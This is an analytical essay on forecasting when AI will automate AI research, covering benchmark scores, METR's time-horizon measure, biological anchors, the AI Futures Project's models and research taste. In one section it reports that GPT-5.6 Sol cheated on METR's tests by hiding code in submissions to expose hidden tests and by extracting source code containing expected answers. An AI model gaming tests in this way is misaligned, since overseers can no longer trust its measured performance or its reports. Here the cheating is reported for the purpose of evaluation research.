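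Models with similar scores can also differ a great deal in practical work. In Epoch AI's data, the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 146 on the index and Claude Opus 4 scores 143. But on METR's measure of task length, Claude's 50% time horizon is 86 minutes and Gemini's is 39. The uncertainty intervals overlap on both measures, so the reversal may be partly noise, but a three-point lead on the index does not guarantee longer autonomous work. Laboratory work differs even more from the benchmarks, since much of it has no fixed scoring rule.

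### Training towards the test

Benchmark scores may also overstate progress even on the kinds of task they cover. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on training language models, argues in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that developers treat popular benchmarks as "training goals" rather than unseen tests. Developers can't honestly train on the test questions themselves, but Lambert says they commonly pay thousands to millions of dollars for new data that looks practically identical. If so, a rise from 5% to 90% in eighteen months may mainly reflect developers' decision to work on that benchmark.

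Developers can buy thousands of exercises in the same style as a benchmark's questions. This is a stronger objection than the familiar one about leaked questions, because writing new questions largely solves leakage but doesn't prevent training on similar exercises. Leakage is still a real problem, and Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to some of Chinchilla's results because of it.

Some evidence suggests that progress extends beyond particular test sets. Kaplan and colleagues measured their models' loss on books and Wikipedia as well as on the kind of web text used in training, and the losses fell roughly in parallel. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems every year, so AI systems' top results there can't come from memorised answers. One of the four measures of progress in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* includes results from MathArena, which uses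 problems from recent competitions, but it mixes them with older public problems and so can't isolate the gains on new ones.

The olympiad results are good evidence against memorisation, but weaker evidence against Lambert's view, because developers can train on decades of past competition problems. Fully answering him would require steady gains on a kind of task that no developer had aimed at, and the evidence here doesn't include such a test. Lambert accepts that models sometimes generalise to new areas, but he describes this as messy to track and thinks researchers mostly solve the domains they focus on.

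Lambert's objection weakens forecasts of automated coding less than it might seem to. An Interconnects reader who thinks a rapid intelligence explosion is likely replied that his account of benchmarks is compatible with *AI 2027*. Developers very much want models that can do AI research. If they reliably improve whatever they can test, they will improve models on at least the parts of research with quick, checkable results, which include much of the coding but little of the choice of research questions.

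## Extending the trend in task length

A time horizon is measured in hours of skilled human work, a unit that has meaning outside the measure, unlike a point on Epoch AI's index. It also has no upper limit, because tasks can always get longer, whereas benchmark scores stop at 100%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Witkin quotes this judgement in *Against the METR graph* and argues against it.

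### How the measurement works

METR starts by timing people on a set of tasks. The original study used 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data by rules inferred from examples takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to achieve a thirtyfold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, made more than 800 attempts lasting 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. For 21 tasks, METR had no timings and used its researchers' estimates.

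Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure. To these results it fits a logistic curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is how long the task takes people, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ is how steeply $p$ falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero, so $p$ is 50%.

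With $\beta = 1$, the formula reduces to $p = h/(h+t)$. A model with a 12-hour horizon would complete 80% of 3-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks, 20% of 48-hour tasks, and about 7% of tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours). The model would therefore sometimes fail at tasks shorter than its horizon. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, points out that the horizon also isn't the length of time an agent can work unattended.

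The same curve gives an 80% horizon of $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$, which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when $\beta$ is 1 and less when the curve is shallower. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler rule, in which a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. Under that rule the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, so the measured gap is somewhat wider than a constant failure rate would produce. METR did not have enough data to measure horizons at 95% or above with any confidence.

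The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the model's release date:

$$\ln h = a + b \cdot (\text{release date}), \qquad \text{doubling time} = \frac{\ln 2}{b}$$

Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, doubling every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. Kwa and colleagues trust this growth rate more than any single model's horizon, because unusually easy tasks lengthen every model's horizon but leave the growth rate roughly the same.

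### Horizons and doubling times since GPT-4

In January 2026 METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite of 228 tasks. The table below draws on accounts of METR's results in Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The dates are release dates, except in the last two rows, which give the month METR published its result.

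| Model | Date | 50% horizon (95% interval) | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Lee |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | Lee |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | Metavert |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5 to 66) | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | The Decoder |
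| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on scoring | The Decoder |

METR does not test every release because its capacity is limited, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. As of early October, the page listed no updates after 8 May.

The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on where the fit begins. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. Later estimates mostly fall between 89 and 131 days. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time at roughly four months. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon.

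The choice of tasks also affects the results. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the old suite, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and 3 hours 34 minutes when METR first ran it on the new one. METR acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

### From a horizon to a date

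The extrapolation formula given earlier converts a target horizon into a date. The wait until that date is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between the current horizon and the target.

Kwa and colleagues chose one working month, 167 hours, as their target. New employees typically start to be useful after about that long, so a system with a one-month horizon might be able to pick up the background knowledge a job requires.

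Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026. The target is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings away. If the 80% horizon is a quarter as long, it starts at 3 hours and the target is 5.8 doublings away.

| Trend | Doubling time | One month at 50% success | One month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | July 2027 |
| Later readings | 122 days | May 2027 | January 2028 |
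| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | March 2028 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | March 2029 |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the forecast date by two doublings, or between six and thirteen months. The delay would be longer if the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons were wider. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that, on the old suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. That is a nearly elevenfold gap, or 3.4 doublings.

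Much of the difference is probably noise. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They compared METR's usual method, which fits a separate $\beta$ to each model, with one that fits a single $\beta$ to all models. The shared $\beta$ predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. If $\beta$ is the same for all models, so is the ratio between the two horizons, and the four-to-sixfold range is a better guide than one model's result.

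These dates are much earlier than METR's own. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues gave mid-2029 as their central estimate for a one-month horizon, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They said the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 would move the date up to around 2027, but they had little confidence in that trend because it was based on seven models.

Chan, Winter and colleagues based their mid-2028 date on the same data. In a supporting note, they cite a doubling time of about seven months that shortened to about three from 2024, and extend the faster trend to tasks needing "several months of human expert time". They do not specify a starting horizon, a success rate or a number of hours. If the horizon starts at 12 hours and doubles every 89 days, it reaches three working months (about 500 hours) in May 2027, six months in August 2027 and more than five working years by mid-2028. The published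 date is therefore about a year later than this trend implies, and a doubling time of around five months would be enough to meet it. A four-month doubling time also gives a date of July 2028 for three-month tasks at 80% success. These estimates are for tasks like METR's, and whether a system that completes them could run a research project is a separate question.

### Too few long tasks

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the lower bound on its horizon is much firmer than the upper bound. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

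Claude Opus 4.6's interval of 5 to 66 hours spans 3.7 doublings. With a doubling time of 122 days, the one-month horizon would arrive in October 2027 if extrapolated from the bottom of the interval and in July 2026 if extrapolated from the top. Starting from a record-setting model may also make the date too early, because a model is more likely to set a record when its horizon is overestimated. Claude Opus 4.6's measured horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. If the true figure was 6 hours, every date in the table would be one doubling time later.

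Published uncertainty bands can leave this problem out. *The Customer Is the Builder* projects METR's horizons to a workday, week, month and year. It computes its uncertainty bands by resampling the models 10,000 times, and notes that they do not include uncertainty from METR's sample of tasks. It also follows METR's rule of excluding models with horizons above 16 hours, which removes the least reliable measurements and the most recent progress.

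The evidence for how long people take on long tasks is also weak. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that experts set the length of 29% of tasks in the whole suite.

If every estimate were too long by the same factor, the growth rate would not change, but an error that varies with task length could distort it. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for which annotators had estimated the human times. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspected that the annotators had underestimated the times for the easiest problems, which would make weak models look weaker and growth look steeper. Experts who overestimate the times for 20-hour tasks would also make growth look steeper.

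METR has responded by building longer tasks, a need it stated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In September it assessed how Claude Opus 5.5 was likely to affect AI research, using five tasks that included a budget version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible (METR, 2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, which adds tasks far longer than those in the old suite. Some capabilities still follow an exponential trend, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

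### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Some critics reject human time as a measure of task difficulty. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but thinks this premise is flawed. One of his examples is a payment-processing task with a 3,000-word specification, which took experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. Such a task may take people a long time because it has many details, even if none is especially hard, and an AI model writes code much faster than a person does.

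Task length still predicts AI success well. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the logarithm of human time accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in models' average success rates. Nguyen and Fithian also find a good relationship overall, but between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

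This is a problem for fits that start in 2023 or early 2024, because models crossed the easy stretch in that period. It does not explain the pace since then. The increase from o1's 40 minutes in December 2024 to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours fourteen months later amounts to 4.2 doublings, or one about every 102 days, all above the flat stretch.

Witkin objects that the people whose times METR measured were a small, biased sample of its peers, and METR's own data show that the choice of people matters a great deal. On a set of changes to METR's internal code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it, and AI agents performed as the contractors' times would predict. If the target is a month's work by someone who already knows the project, dividing the current horizon by 5 to 18 adds 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which delays the date by nine to seventeen months at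 four months per doubling. That correction is substantial, but it falls far short of supporting Witkin's conclusion that the benchmark "tells us almost nothing".

### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks have clear criteria for success, while workplace goals can change during a project and colleagues may disagree about the outcome. Witkin takes his list of such differences from METR's paper, which also mentions that the tasks involve no other agents and rarely limit resources or penalize mistakes.

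To test whether this affected the trend, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as novelty and a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. If the same is true of real work, messiness delays the date when models can do tasks of a given length by a fixed number of doubling times, without slowing the growth. The test can't establish that, because even the messiest of these tasks were scored automatically.

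Evidence from outside the suite is less favourable. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google are far shorter than those METR measures, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeeded at 35% of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October 2026, whereas one would expect agents with a 12-hour horizon to succeed at well over half.

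METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

METR has also tried measuring AI agents' ability in money instead of time. Its "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. METR applied it to a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, where people spend about $2,500, or 16 hours of work, for each 1% gain. Six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The top figure corresponds to about 21 hours of human work, not far from the longest time horizons, although METR considers the human cost very uncertain. The task avoids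 one artificial feature of the main suite, the pass mark, but it is still scored simply by timing the training run.

### Fitting and scoring

Some changes to the method have little effect on the projected dates. In March 2026 METR corrected its fitting procedure, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, according to its note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 5.3 hours in January's table to about 4.9. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, so it would delay the projected dates by about six weeks if horizons double every four months.

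The treatment of cheating has a much larger effect. METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

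The estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours, when runs in which the model cheated were counted as failures, to over 270 hours, when they were counted as successes. The difference is 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. By the highest estimate, the model had already reached the one-month horizon in June 2026. METR does not consider any of the figures a reliable measure of the model's ability. Counting the runs as failures is better for forecasting automated research, because an experiment that reaches its target by reading the answer has produced no result. This may still understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating.

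### Exponential, faster or S-shaped

METR's statistical model does not use release dates when it estimates horizons, so the exponential is a pattern in the results rather than an assumption of the method, as Nguyen and Fithian stress. They do not dispute the pattern. But the doubling time falls from 196 to 131 to 89 days as the starting point moves later, which doesn't look like a single exponential. The growth may be accelerating steadily, may have switched to a faster exponential around 2024, or may be in a temporary burst.

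Kwa and colleagues note that an artificial general intelligence could technically have an infinite time horizon, since it would match people on tasks of every length. An exponential never reaches infinity, so growth in the time horizon would have to become faster than exponential before such a system arrived. This argument doesn't establish when that would happen. In August 2025, a reader replying to tdo saw GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*, which reached four hours by the end of that year.

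AI's contribution to its own development could also make task length grow faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's November report on Anthropic, which found that the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If time horizons keep their past relationship to the index, their doubling time would roughly halve. However, the finding covers only one company and partly reflects unreleased models.

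Slower growth in computing power would instead slow the trend, and Kwa and colleagues expect better algorithms to offset only part of this effect. An S-curve would be hard to recognise in advance. Suppose the horizon follows a standard S-curve that levels off at exactly one working month, so that it never reaches the target in the table. The growth rate on such a curve falls in proportion to the horizon's share of the ceiling. At 12 hours, the horizon would be only 7% of the ceiling, and the doubling time would have lengthened from 89 days to 96, a change too small to detect in data this noisy. The growth rate would not halve until the horizon reached about 84 hours, far longer than the longest tasks in the suite that METR used until November.

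## Turning a trend into a date for automated research

METR's data don show what time horizon AI would need before an AI company could do without its engineers. Kwa and colleagues chose one month, and their date depends on that choice. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, asks in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), "is a 1 month 80% horizon enough? Or do we need 100 years?" A century is about ten doublings longer than a month, so at four months per doubling, requiring the longer horizon would move the date back by more than three years.

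Other trends also need a level that corresponds to automated research before they can give a date. At the end of 2025, the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion and growing roughly fourfold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, around the end of 2031. But nobody knows how much revenue a company would have when it automated its research.

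### Biological anchors

An older approach takes the level from biology. In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, when human-level AI would arrive, as the writer Scott Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors*. Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train something comparable to a human brain, how fast the compute available for training would grow, and how much better algorithms would reduce the requirement. Forecasters combine the last two into "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If physical compute grows by a factor $c$ each year and efficiency by a factor $s$, the wait in years is

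$$T = \frac{\log(\text{compute needed} / \text{compute available now})}{\log(c \cdot s)}.$$

Cotra averaged over several estimates of the compute needed. The highest was all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. She arrived at a median date of 2050 for AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's.

In this formula, the growth rates matter more than the requirement. Suppose, as an invented example, that the requirement is ten billion times the compute available in 2020 and that physical compute grows 1.6-fold a year. The wait is then 31 years if algorithms improve by 30% a year and 11 years if they improve fivefold a year. A tenfold error in the requirement would change the 31-year wait by only about three years.

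Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that a forecast centred on the 2050s is no longer plausible, although most of the assumptions that Cotra's contemporaries attacked have held up. He attributes the error mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress, which was far too low. A later model by Tom Davidson supports this diagnosis. It set the compute requirement in the same way as Cotra's and originally predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated with newer data on compute and algorithms.

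A reply, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, argues that the method itself failed. Multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of two or so, because some of the errors cancel. Five such guesses typically give a product off by a bit less than a factor of five. But if one guess has no connection to what it is meant to estimate, careful work on the others won't help. The reply's main example is the evolutionary estimate, over 90% of which comes from nematode worms. The reply also attributes much of the recent speed-up to reasoning models, which use compute in a way Cotra's scaling assumptions left out.

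Cotra guessed that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph criticized this method in a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, pointing out that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. That is a good reason to distrust the requirement, but even a hundredfold mistake in it would move the date in the example by about six years, so Alexander's explanation better fits an error of decades.

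Some readers suspected that Cotra's institution had wanted an answer that would not cause alarm. Alexander came to doubt this, because only one study of algorithmic progress existed when Cotra wrote. The Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* had already recommended using the report to set rough limits on the date, which is about as much as such uncertain inputs can support.

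### Replacing the brain with a benchmark

In its December 2025 model, the AI Futures Project takes METR's time-horizon trend, guesses what 80% horizon an automated coder would need, and works out how much effective compute would produce that horizon. It then simulates the growth of effective compute, which may slow if chips, money or staff run short and may speed up as AI does more of the research. The Project runs many simulations with different inputs to get a spread of dates. Data support only some of the inputs, and the Project calls the rest intuitive guesses.

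One of these guesses is about whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier. Kokotajlo expects it to, because he thinks the horizon must eventually become infinite. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, which describes the timeline model behind *AI 2027*, gave another reason. For people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks, although this may not hold for AI. In the faster-than-exponential version of that model, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

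If the first doubling takes $d$ months and each later one takes $q$ times as long as its predecessor, then $n$ doublings take

$$T = d \cdot \frac{1 - q^n}{1 - q}.$$

In an invented example, the 80% horizon starts at 3 hours and the first doubling takes four months. Reaching a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, requires 9.4 doublings, and reaching three working years requires 11.0.

| Each doubling takes | Wait for a one-year horizon | Wait for a three-year horizon |
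|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 25 months | 27 months |
| the same time | 38 months | 44 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 58 months | 74 months |

In 2025 the writer titotal published a critique of the *AI 2027* timeline model that focused on the shape of this curve and the forecast's sensitivity to its starting values. The formula shows why both matter. When $q$ is 0.9, even infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first, so the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The forecast date then depends mostly on the assumed curve and surprisingly little on the starting horizon. If the example started from 3 minutes instead of 3 hours, the three-year horizon would arrive just six months later. With a constant doubling time, the delay would be two years.

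The Project acknowledged other faults in the old model in its December post. The model left out diminishing returns, so if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, AI software efficiency would also grow twice as fast forever. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. With median inputs, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, or September 2028 if horizons grew exponentially. The new model predicted December 2031. The Project attributed about two years of the five-year difference to the smaller speed-up from AI, and about one year each to slower growth in compute and staff, the compute needed for experiments, and revised inputs. Most of the delay therefore came from better modelling, and relatively little from new evidence.

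The Project kept the accelerating curve as its default but lets users change it. Switching to a pure exponential, with Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, made his date for an automated coder five years later, 2034. Using the faster doubling time of about four months brought it forward to 2030. One reader of titotal's critique made the horizon grow exponentially with effective compute and got 2042. Titotal's objection to the curve also applies to the new model, because the model's dates still depend heavily on an input that nobody can measure well.

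### Research taste with its own growth rate

The model's first stage ends with an automated coder. The next milestone is an AI system that makes human researchers unnecessary because its research taste matches that of the company's best researcher. The model represents taste separately from coding, with its own rate of improvement.

Suppose a company's AI can program any experiment in a minute, but its chips can run only 100 experiments a month. Faster coding no longer helps much, and progress depends on which 100 experiments the company runs. Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author, estimates that an experiment chosen by a top researcher is about four times as useful as one chosen by a median researcher. If the AI's taste in experiments improved from the median researcher's level to the top researcher's, 100 experiments could be as useful as 400 were before.

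This builds a bottleneck into an extrapolation. The model incorporates, at least in part, the sceptic's premises that AI research needs taste and that current systems lack it. But it replaces the claim that nothing under way will supply taste with a rate at which taste improves. A sceptic can enter a low rate and an optimist a high one, which turns their disagreement into a difference of years between their forecasts. In the median case of the December model, if taste were the only source of progress, it would improve too slowly to sustain an acceleration, and each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, each doubling would instead take less time than the last.

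However, the growth rate comes from indirect evidence. The Project looked at how quickly AI systems had moved through the range of human ability on various other measures and assumed that taste would behave similarly. Anyone who thinks taste differs in kind from those abilities will reject this assumption, and the model includes no separate evidence for it. In its most recent update, though, the Project began using a then-unpublished evaluation of taste itself, and Lifland raised his estimate of the growth rate slightly as a result.

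Thomas Kwa of METR leaves taste out. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he objects that the AI Futures model has 33 parameters, one of which can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. His own model has eight. He treats early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding already involves, and ignores later improvements in it. The automated share of AI research, $f$, follows an S-curve that approaches 100% without reaching it:

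$$f = \frac{1}{1 + (E_{\text{half}}/E)^{v}}$$

Here $E$ is effective compute, $E_{\text{half}}$ is the amount at which AI can do half the tasks, and $v$ is how readily more capable models turn into more automation. Kwa still has to set a level, so he guesses that AI could do between a quarter and a half of the work in January 2026.

Suppose the automated share was one half and $v$ is one third, which is within Kwa's range. Going from 50% to 99% would then take about a million times more effective compute. Kwa estimates that physical compute grows 2.6-fold a year and software progress adds a factor of five, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If that pace held, 99% automation would arrive in a little over five years, in 2031. Starting from a quarter would add more than a year. His simulations, which let these growth rates change, give a median of late 2032. He spent about 15 hours on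 the project and doesn't put much weight on the exact date. But the result suggests that a forecast for the early 2030s doesn't require an accelerating time horizon or superhuman taste.

### The medians in 2026

In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland says the scenario in *AI 2027* followed a timeline close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved to late 2029. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave late 2030. He moved this to mid-2032 by hand, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data that it doesn't represent.

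In April, both forecasts shifted to earlier dates. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update's figure for Lifland's previous median, early 2032, is slightly earlier than the December figure.

Kokotajlo made two main changes. He shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, citing METR's revised test suite, results for new models, and a second look at older data. He also cut the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one. He attributed the second change to how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was, which is a judgement about the horizon required rather than a measurement of the trend.

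The Project doesn't say how much each change contributed, but the small example gives a rough idea. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, cutting the first doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 shortens the wait for a three-year horizon from 38 months to 27. Lowering the requirement to one year then shortens the wait by only two more months. With a constant doubling time, the faster trend shortens the wait by 16 months and the lower requirement by another 6. So the faster trend probably accounts for most of Kokotajlo's revision. Lifland's forecast supports this, because it moved by a similar amount after he shortened his doubling time to 4.5 months, and the update reports no change to his requirement.

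In December, Kokotajlo thought a slowdown was more likely than not within a year or two, because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same pace, but the new results showed no slowdown yet. Similarly, Cotra writes in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that her January forecast for the 50% time horizon in 2026 already looked too conservative by early March.

### From task length to uplift

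By the summer, the Project had concluded that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a way of setting the level, and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponded to an automated coder. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it gave the most weight to coding uplift instead. An uplift of 2 means that engineers work twice as fast with AI as without it, and an uplift of 1 means no benefit. The simple version of the method assumes that the benefit, uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate:

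$$T = d \cdot \log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{\text{needed}} - 1}{U_{\text{now}} - 1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the level for an automated coder at 20. The benefit, which is uplift minus 1, then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one of his numbers at a time.

| Change | Wait |
|---|---|
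| None | 21 months |
| Uplift is now 1.2 | 33 months |
| Uplift is now 4 | 13 months |
| The benefit doubles every 3.5 months | 15 months |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 months |

The two alternative values for current uplift come from a METR study, which measured 1.04 to 1.2, and an April survey of Anthropic staff, which gave an average of 4. METR thought selection effects had made its figures too low. The evidence for the growth rate is weaker. The Project compared the April survey with one from seven months earlier, which gave 1.25, and adjusted for an unusually capable new model to get a doubling time of 3.5 months. But the earlier figure was a median among heavy users of Claude's coding tool, and the later one was a geometric mean, so some of the apparent growth may come from changes in who answered and how the Project averaged the answers. Kokotajlo's doubling time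 of five months allows for some of this.

Forecasts based on uplift, time horizons and revenue gave similar dates for an automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that these people may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. It also acknowledges that Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he set his uplift inputs.

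The medians moved only slightly earlier in this update. The Project also clarified that its dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a delay caused by regulation or a voluntary pause would not make them wrong. Brendan Halstead, a new contributor to the forecast, thought the model too confident. With his inputs it gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60%. One of his concerns was that poor judgement or misaligned behaviour in AI systems might become the limiting factor and slow the growth of uplift.

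A reader of the update objected to using uplift to decide when an automated coder has arrived. The Project counts one as having arrived when a company would rather dismiss its human engineers than stop using AI for coding, but a large speed-up doesn't show that AI can do the work without them. Under Kwa's assumptions, engineers would get a twentyfold uplift if AI did 95% of the work almost instantly and people did the other 5%. If AI couldn't do that last 5%, dismissing the engineers would leave the work unfinished. In its full model, the Project deals with this by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task.

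## Research taste and new ideas as missing abilities

The AI Futures Project's model gives research taste its own growth rate, on the assumption that taste improves much as other abilities have. Sceptics instead expect AI systems that could program any experiment but would not know which ones were worth running.

### Why taste might not follow the trend

Models can learn from their own attempts at coding because there are many problems to practice on and each attempt can be checked quickly and reliably. But a field may produce only a handful of important research ideas in a decade, and published papers describe the ones that worked, with little about the equally promising ones that researchers tried and dropped. Important ideas also can't be judged quickly or reliably, because their importance depends partly on what other people manage to build on them. If a model proposed such an idea today,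 its developer wouldn't know to reward it.

Good ideas are also hard to pick out because they are rare. Suppose that one idea in a thousand is important, and that a model approves 90% of the important ideas and 5% of the others. From 1,000 ideas it would approve about 51, of which about one would be important. The model would classify about 95% of the ideas correctly, but nearly all the ideas it approved would be unimportant. Someone would still have to try all 51, and might not recognise the important one after trying it.

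When sceptics say that models lack taste or creativity, they may mean that models can't come up with new ideas, can't tell good ideas from bad ones, or can't change course when a project is failing. For example, a researcher might train a model on corrected versions of its own arithmetic mistakes. An AI system in her place might never think of the experiment. It might list the experiment among a hundred proposals but choose a worse one. Or it might choose well, get a disappointing result, and spend a month adding checks to a project she would have abandoned after a day. Any of these weaknesses would keep the system from being an automated AI researcher, but showing that it has one doesn't show that it has the others.

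### Coming up with ideas

The claim that models can't produce new ideas was already doubtful in 2024. In a blind comparison, experts rated research ideas from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than ideas from human researchers. To compare the ideas after execution, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote up their results. Another 58 experts reviewed the projects without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table gives average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

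| Criterion | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
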